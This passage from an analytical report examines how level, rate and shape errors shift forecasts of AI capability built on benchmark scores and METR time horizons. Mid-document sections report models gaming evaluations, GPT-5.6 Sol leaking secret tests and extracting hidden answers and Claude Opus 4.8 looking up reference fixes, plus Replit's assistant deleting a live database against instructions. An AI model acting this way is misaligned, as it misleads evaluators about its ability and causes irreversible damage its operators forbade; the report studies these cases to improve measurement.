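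These delays assume a level error. If the score is 80% instead of 90% after 24 months because growth was slow from the start, going from 80% to 90% takes 5.4 months instead of 4.4. If it is 80% because faulty tasks cap scores at 85%, the score will never reach 90%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The estimated success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, a rise of 1.28 on the logit scale, or 0.183 a month. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes 24 months, the same as for the invented benchmark. If the trend continued, the agents would reach 50% about three and a half months after October and 90% in early 2028.

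That projection uses only two points, so an error in one of them changes the slope as well as the level. If the October figure were 10% lower, at 31.5%, the wait for 90% would grow from 15.4 months to 18.5. Less than one month of the difference comes from the lower starting point, and the rest comes from slower growth. The tasks also come from the company's own research, so their mix may change from month to month, unlike that of a fixed benchmark.

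### Ten per cent of compute or of an index

In forecasts based on training compute, a 10% error matters very little: it moved Owen's date for BIG-Bench Hard by three weeks.

On a capability index, "10%" has no fixed meaning because the zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, so a 10% error is 15 points, or about 13 months of growth at 14 points a year. On the original scale, GPT-5's capability is 2.65, and a 10% error is about six months of growth. A forecaster should give an error on such a scale in points or months of growth.

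We can interpret an error in the index's growth rate by converting it into time horizons. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's 80% horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in the index. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. If the index grew 10% more slowly, the doubling time would be 4.8 months.

### Level and rate errors in the time horizon

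Solving the exponential formula for time gives the number of months until a horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every D months reaches a target H:

t = D × log₂(H/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting horizon and the target. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours, which is METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and doubles every four months. A target of 167 hours, or one work month, is 10.4 times the start. Reaching it takes 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months.

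If the starting horizon is 10% shorter, or 14.4 hours, the target is 14.1 months away. If it is 10% longer, the target is 13.0 months away. A 10% error in the starting horizon therefore moves the date by about half a month. If the doubling time is 10% longer than expected, every doubling takes 10% longer, so the wait also grows by 10%, or 1.35 months.

A 10% error in the starting horizon shifts the predicted date by the same amount however distant the target is, while the shift from a 10% error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings needed to reach the target. The two shifts are equal at about one and a half doublings, and for more distant targets the error in the doubling time matters more.

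Newer figures put the work month closer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to that report, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a work month is only 2.1 doublings, or 7.4 months, away. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach it in spring 2027. The calculation from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in early 2026 also gives spring 2027. Over this shorter distance, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by three weeks, hardly more than a 10% error in the horizon does.

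### METR's claim that the dates are robust

METR made the same argument about much larger errors when it introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues wrote that if all their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the arrival time would change by only "around 2 years". A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at their doubling time of seven months. With a doubling time of four months, they would take only 13 months, so faster growth makes the date less sensitive to errors in the starting horizon.

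Kwa and colleagues give an example of both kinds of error using OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a work month. Assuming a doubling time of 218 days, they calculated that models would reach a work month 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. A 10% error in the horizon would move the date by about a month, and a 10% error in the doubling time would move it by nearly six months.

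The claim is arithmetically correct, but it only covers errors in the level. In the same post, METR was "fairly confident" of a growth rate between one and four doublings a year. At those rates, eight doublings would take between two and eight years.

METR also tested how random errors affected the forecast. It altered its data 10,000 times, for example by resampling the tasks or multiplying their lengths by random factors, and calculated a new date each time. The middle 80% of the dates fell within a range of about two years, centred on late 2029. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 made the date about two and a half years earlier, a shift larger than the width of that range. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much the forecast depends on the choice of period.

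Naam objects to a different part of the argument. He finds that the 80% horizons predicted from the capability index are 33 times too long for real work at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. He accepts that an exponential trend closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. At four months per doubling, the 33-fold gap would take 20 months to close. But he argues that the horizon for real work is growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend. If it doubled once a year (an invented figure), the same gap would take five years to close. METR's robustness claim holds for real work only if the horizon for real work grows as fast as the horizon on METR's tasks.

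### How a level error can become a rate error

An error in the horizons leaves the doubling time unchanged only if it changes every model's horizon by the same factor. METR's estimates for recent models are more sensitive to the choice of analysis than those for older ones. In its March 2026 review, METR reports that other reasonable success curves shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Correcting errors in the task lengths might shorten the best models' horizons by about another 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven.

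When METR combined some of these corrections, its lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 9 minutes, less than half the published 12 hours. Suppose we draw a simple trend line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour in February 2025, to Opus 4.6 a year later. With the published figure, the doubling time is 3.3 months and the horizon reaches a work month 12.7 months after Opus 4.6. If we lower Opus 4.6's horizon to METR's lowest estimate but keep the doubling time, that date is four months later. But if we also recalculate the doubling time, leaving Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at one hour, it rises to 5.1 months and the date is 13 months later, or 25.5 months after Opus 4.6.

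This is an extreme case, since it uses only two models and the lowest estimate for one of them. A line through many models over several years would tilt much less. METR (2026) argues that the tasks behind its original trend ranged in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grew with task length would have had little effect on the doubling time. But it accepts that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

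### Small errors in the date, large errors in the horizon

So far we have fixed a target horizon and predicted the date it will be reached. An error in the doubling time has a much larger effect if we instead fix the date and predict the horizon. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes with a doubling time of four months, and with one 10% shorter or longer.

| Time from the start | D = 4 months | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.4 months |
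|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 2 years | 64 | 102 | 44 |
| 3 years | 512 | 1,024 | 290 |

From a starting horizon of 16 hours, the expected doubling time gives a horizon of about 4.1 working years after three years. The shorter doubling time gives twice that, about 8.2 working years, and the longer one gives 43% less, about 2.3. Yet the date at which the horizon reaches 4.1 working years moves by only 3.6 months in either direction. Two forecasters could therefore disagree by a factor of three or four about the horizon on a given day while agreeing closely on when systems will reach a certain horizon.

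The effect is lopsided because the error is in the exponent. Three years allows nine doublings if each takes four months, ten if each takes 3.6 months, or 8.2 if each takes 4.4 months. The gap grows over longer periods, and after five years the forecast based on 3.6-month doublings is more than three times the one based on four-month doublings.

### Which errors move the date most?

The next table ranks the errors by how far they move the predicted date for a one-month horizon. All rows but one start from a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, which puts the one-month horizon 13.5 months away. The last column is for a horizon of 4.1 working years, which is 36 months away.

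| Source of error | Kind | Shift for one month of work | Shift for 4.1 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon levels off below the target | Shape | Never reached | Never reached |
| Horizon for real work is 33 times shorter | Level | 20 months later | 20 months later |
| Starting horizon is wrong by a factor of ten | Level | 13 months either way | 13 months either way |
| Target requires 80% success instead of 50% | Level | 9 to 14 months later | 9 to 14 months later |
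| Quadratic curve instead of a straight line | Shape | 10 months earlier | 31 months earlier, for 125 years of work |
| Doubling time is 196 days | Rate | 8 months later | 22 months later |
| Growth is 1.9 times as fast | Rate | 6 months earlier | 17 months earlier |
| Different choice of tasks, a factor of two | Level | 4 months either way | 4 months either way |
| Doubling time is 89 days | Rate | 4 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
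| Different success curve, 35% shorter horizon | Level | 2.5 months later | 2.5 months later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Shape | 1.5 months earlier | 11.5 months earlier |
| Doubling time is wrong by 10% | Rate | 1.4 months either way | 3.6 months either way |
| Starting horizon is wrong by 10% | Level | 0.6 months either way | 0.6 months either way |

The quadratic row is the exception. It comes from the statistical reanalysis of METR's data, which started from a shorter horizon and so had further to go. The factor of two for the choice of tasks is METR's rough guide to the width of its intervals. The intervals are wider for the latest models. Lee reports METR's range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, a spread of 15 months at a doubling time of four months.

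Forecasters can easily overlook the choice of success rate, which the row on success rates covers. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts the date for 80% success nine months later. The gap can be larger for a single model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, nearly an elevenfold difference. With a gap that large, someone who takes the date for 50% success as the date for 80% success could be more than a year too early, even if the trend is right.

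The 1.9 figure is the speed-up in Anthropic's capability index, so applying it to the time horizon assumes that the horizon would speed up equally. Doing so may also count some of the acceleration twice, since recent models already influence the four-month doubling time. According to Infobae, METR gave a wider range for Anthropic's overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, the one-month horizon would come three to nine months early. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the assessment had several plausible interpretations.

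Which error moves the date most depends on how distant the target is. For one month of work, a tenfold error in the starting horizon moves the date more than switching between a four-month and a 196-day doubling time, but for 4.1 years of work, the doubling time matters more. The effect of a small change in acceleration grows even faster with distance. Zvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that such changes can become "dramatic differences" in when things happen. That is true of distant targets, which arrive almost a year earlier if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but a one-month horizon arrives only six weeks earlier.

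All of these calculations treat all doublings as equivalent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions this. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian let data from 228 tasks and 26 models determine the shape of the curve, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

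If models' ability rose steadily, their horizons would grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly after that. A doubling time fitted to the 2-to-30-minute range would make the dates predicted for longer horizons too early. But growth in METR's measured horizons didn't slow. The horizons doubled about every 3.7 months between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, and about every 3.3 months from there to Opus 4.6. On Fithian's scale, this suggests that ability rose faster after early 2025, unless the newest models' horizons were overestimated. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by fitting the trend only to horizons above 30 minutes, but that leaves just over a year of data before METR's older suite ran out of long tasks.

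## Can current tests detect a 10% error?

Many well-known AI benchmarks have between a few dozen and a few hundred tasks, which limits how small a difference they can reveal. If a benchmark's tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, the standard error of a score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way. The hardest part of FrontierMath, called Tier 4, has 43 research-level problems, so a score of 50% on it has a margin of about 15 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the margin is about 4 points.

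Each Tier 4 problem is worth 2.3 points, so a ten-point miss is about four problems. Suppose the forecast is 50% and the system can really solve 40% of problems like these. A single run on 43 problems would score significantly below 50% only about one time in four. The table shows roughly how many tasks a benchmark needs to detect differences of various sizes four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level.

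| Difference to detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| A score of 40% where the forecast was 50% | 190 |
| A score of 70% where the forecast was 80% | 140 |
| Growth 10% slower than forecast, giving 77.7% instead of 80% | 2,400 |
| Two systems at 50% and 60%, each tested on different tasks | 390 each |
| The same two systems tested on the same tasks | 150 |

The last row assumes that the two systems get different results on a fifth of the tasks. Testing both systems on the same tasks helps because tasks that both solve, or both fail, give no evidence about which is better.

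SWE-bench Verified is therefore large enough to detect a ten-point error in the forecast, but it would need nearly five times as many tasks to detect a growth rate 10% below the forecast in the two-year example used earlier. Forecasters who only want to predict the score on those exact 500 tasks can ignore most of this problem, because the choice of tasks is then not a source of error and only random variation between runs remains. But people usually care about the score as evidence of how well a system writes software in general.

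### Faults in the tasks

The formula also assumes that the scoring is correct. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, including seven of the 50 in Tier 4.

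Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to know which model is best, but a forecaster who compared a new score with a trend fitted to old ones would mistake the correction for progress.

Wrong reference answers can distort a benchmark's trend even if nobody corrects them. Suppose a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, spread evenly over easy and hard problems. A system that can solve 10% of the problems scores 8%, and one that can solve 90% scores 72%. The errors lower the weak system's score by two points and the strong system's by 18, so progress appears to slow down.

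OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found flawed tests in about 16% of the whole benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the end of 2025 was six points too high. The sampling margin at that score is only 3.4 points, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. The flawed tests could explain it, in which case the forecast would have been right about the models' ability even though it missed their benchmark score.

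When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks came from real software projects and many were too strict, too vague or misleading.

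Another fault of SWE-bench Pro pushes scores up. Hyrax (2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts and found that in 63% of them the model had looked up the original programmers' fix, either in the project's recorded history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help.

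If no model could honestly pass a broken task, the highest honest score would be 70%, and even 73% is above that. Either some of the broken tasks are still solvable or the model was trained on some of the solutions. Broken tasks lower scores and solutions in the training data raise them, so a forecast within a few points of the published score may be close partly because these errors cancel out.

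The grading of a test can also change. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a composite index of model performance, replaced the AI models that grade some of its tests. Scores rose slightly although no model had improved, and the rankings hardly moved.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in March, reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that at least two of the ten finished each accepted game. Leading models are tested on 55 games that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, keeps private.

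The score depends on how many actions the system needs. For each level it completes, it earns

(actions a typical successful person needs / actions the system needs)²

up to a limit slightly above the human level. Later levels count for more. A system that needs 10% more actions than a person earns 83% of the credit for a level, and one that needs twice as many earns 25%. A 10% difference in efficiency can therefore appear as a 17-point difference in score. ARC Prize stops the system once it has used five times as many actions as a person, when it could earn at most 4%.

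The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. A model that completed only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7% on that game. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had tested the model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, used for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize also varied the amount of reasoning it requested.

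| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points in one harness and by about three in the other. In the Standard harness, the model scored lower with low effort than with no reasoning.

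In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the September results support its explanation.

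ARC Prize also has a reason for using the plain harness. Before the launch, researchers built a harness around a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. So a score from a harness made for particular games can reflect its designers' ingenuity. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its features are general. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and uses the Standard harness to compare companies.

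Neither score is wrong, but a forecast has to name the harness or nobody can check it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely reported comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the logit scale, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is 3.0, and the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% is 9.4. Fitting a trend to the mixed pair would therefore overstate the growth rate threefold.

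### How precise is a time horizon?

METR's time horizons have wider margins than most benchmark scores. METR says these margins have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. For example, it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Margins generally shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so to narrow a factor of two to 10%, METR would need about 53 times as many independent tasks, or about 12,000 instead of 228.

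An error in the doubling time eventually becomes visible. If the forecast doubling time is 4 months and the true one is 4.4, the error takes 44 months to grow to a factor of two, the usual margin for a single model. By then, a horizon that started at 16 hours would be more than eight working years, and METR would need tasks that long to measure it.

A trend line fitted to many models is more precise than a single measurement, but still not precise enough to detect a 10% error in the doubling time. For models since 2023 on the new task suite, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 18% below the estimate to 23% above it. Even with all the models from 2019 to 2025 on the original suite, the interval runs from 17% below to 14% above.

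METR's choices in analysing the results add further uncertainty. METR first put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, as AIgazine reported, then lowered it to 12 in a correction in March 2026. METR explains that its old fitting procedure penalised steep success curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model that fails few of the available tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. For weak models it tended to come out too short. The mistake made progress look slightly faster than it was.

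In another check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better than the real one. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by being flatter. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. There are few long tasks to constrain the curve at that end.

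METR tried about a dozen other ways of turning the same results into a success curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. METR also left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

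A few tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the curve does. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR used only private tasks, almost entirely because this excluded RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimising programs, which RE-Bench tests. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but even that can be as large as the error we are trying to detect.

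The human times are rough as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by professionals are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length. When METR counted every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%. METR also added random errors about as large as those it thinks the data already contain, and Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

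Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published intervals, and METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. The intervals accurately reflect how little anyone knows, but they're far too wide to test a forecast to within 10%.

### What if the model cheats?

Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 created a new difficulty for the method because METR had to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

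| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

At a doubling time of four months, the highest and lowest of these estimates are about 18 months of progress apart. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The number of cheating attempts may also depend on the wording of the prompts and task instructions.

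METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model's risks, but a measurement can't test the trend if we need the trend to interpret it.

### Costa's audit of the public record

Forecasters could partly make up for imprecise tests by combining many of them. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined whether the public data allow this. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the records didn't fit together. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, up to 12 August 2026.

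Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. Nineteen of the closed systems have no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. A forecaster who wants to relate compute to time horizons therefore has only seven points, close together in time, and cannot tell whether compute or something else that improved over the same period caused horizons to rise.

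Most of the data also come from one source. Of the 71 quantitative findings that Costa recorded, such as benchmark results and field experiments, 52 (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. There are 16 sources in total, but the findings are so concentrated that the effective number of sources is less than two. A fault in METR's tasks or curve fitting would affect all 52 results, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

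Costa then tested whether scores keep the same scale when a benchmark changes version. For the seven systems with horizons on both of METR's task suites, Costa plotted the logarithm of the new horizon against the logarithm of the old one and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite changes every horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.21, a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite has about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one, so progress looks 21% faster on the new suite although the models are the same. This is close to the 26% by which METR's own growth estimate rose when it changed suites.

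Seven systems give the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of scale of about 25%. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31. Costa made the same calculation for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six systems were available, and about 23 would be needed. The estimated change of scale between those two benchmarks also depended on how Costa expressed the scores. The slope was 0.98 with logits, which suggests no change of scale, but 1.31 with plain percentages.

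This is a preprint by a single author, and some of its numbers reflect the sample more than the field. Costa chose the 62 systems and describes them as an audit sample, not a census. Ho and colleagues had gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models, so METR's share of all public results must be far below 73%. More systems could probably be used to link METR's suites, since METR's March analysis lists 20 models on the new suite, most of them older than the suite itself. But even 20 would fall short of 31, and Costa's projection assumes that additional systems would be as evenly spread as the first seven and no noisier. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make a slope look smaller than it is.

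Testers can use fewer shared systems if they choose them to span the whole range of old scores. Costa recommends rerunning a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a test changes. Open-weight models suit this because their developers can't withdraw copies that testers have already downloaded.

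## What does a ten-point difference mean for what a system can do?

A ten-point rise removes a larger share of a system's failures when its score is already high. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the failures, a rise from 80% to 90% removes half, and a rise from 89% to 99% cuts them from 11 in a hundred to 1. Anyone who has to find and repair the failures will notice the last of these far more than the others.

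The contrast is greater for jobs with several steps. Suppose all ten steps of a job must succeed and nobody corrects mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p¹⁰, as with the ten-token answers earlier.

| Success per step | Ten-step job | Hundred-step job | Steps it has an even chance of completing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 | 1 |
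| 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 11% | practically 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A system that improves from 50% to 60% per step still fails almost all ten-step jobs. Going from 80% to 90% triples its success rate on them, and going from 89% to 99% raises it from 31% to 90%. Going from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one point, lets the system complete jobs ten times as long at the same success rate. A benchmark with even a few faulty tasks can't detect a gain that small.

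### Checking and repeating steps

This calculation is too pessimistic if someone can catch a mistake and have the system try again. If a check catches a share c of the errors and the system gets one more attempt, each step succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × c × p

If p is 90% and a check catches every error, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 35% without a check. If the check catches only half the errors, the job succeeds 57% of the time.

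Checking helps most when it takes less effort than doing the step and when a failed step can be undone. Programmers can often run tests and reverse a change, but a deleted database is harder to restore. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability because a person usually reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

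The formula also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but in METR's data, failures cluster on particular tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría's estimate of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length is only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Assuming GPT-5's success curve, it would be nearly eight times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for a model. A model that has failed a task once is therefore more likely than average to fail it again, so repeated attempts help less than the formula implies. However, people can plan around failures that always occur on the same tasks.

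Models can also notice and correct their own mistakes. METR's researchers read samples of failed attempts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems.

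### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. For each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need, it has the same chance of making a fatal mistake, however far it has already come. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

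success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Solving for the length gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, the 90% horizon about two years after, and the 99% horizon about four. If they double every four months, the delays are roughly 7, 11 and 24 months.

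METR's success curves usually fall more gently with task length than a constant hazard predicts. Their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord thought the difference from the constant-hazard prediction was within the margin of error, and that a constant hazard fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two.

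The table compares the two models for GPT-5, using its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. The last column uses a Weibull curve, a standard way to generalise Ord's model by letting the hazard rise or fall during a task. The curve's shape parameter k is 1 for a constant hazard and less than 1 for a falling one.

| GPT-5 | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
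|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 9% | 26% | 23% |

If horizons at every success rate double every four months, the time needed to gain ten points of reliability on tasks of a fixed length depends on the starting success rate. With a constant hazard (the same chance of failure in each minute of work), going from 50% to 60% takes just under two months, from 80% to 90% just over four, and from 89% to 99% about 14. With the slope of METR's curve for GPT-5, the same gains take about 3, 6 and 18 months.

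### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. In these curves, a shape parameter k below 1 means that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, with most around 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. Agents would therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord's first model predicts, and worse on short ones. METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the two can give horizons at 99% success that differ by a factor of 20. Much useful work requires that success rate, and Ord concluded that the horizons for it are "deeply uncertain".

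But a curve fitted to many tasks can't show how the hazard changes within one of them. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and ten minutes on the other half. It completes 93% of the easier one-hour tasks and 2% of the harder ones, an average of 47%. On two-hour tasks, the average is 44%. A single constant hazard that gave 47% at one hour would give 22% at two, so the hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves more generally that a falling success curve of the kind METR fits, with β below 1, is compatible with a constant, falling or rising hazard within each task.

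Zhao uses repeated runs to tell these possibilities apart. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task are as risky as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. The share of one-hour tasks that an agent solves on both attempts should then equal the share of two-hour tasks that it solves on a single attempt. If the share for one-hour tasks is larger, longer tasks are riskier than a constant hazard implies.

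None of Zhao's main tests on METR's public data gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five best models on the older suite, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the evidence for a rising hazard was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten best models.

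The method assumes that a two-hour task is like a longer version of a one-hour task, which nobody can check with these data. An apparent rise could mean that mistakes compound, or only that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. Zhao's study is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Its negative result is that Hamilton's k of 0.6 doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed through a task. This result is more secure than the rest of the study because it follows from the shape of the curves. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to find out whether agents do become less likely to fail.

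### Does AI ability have a scale?

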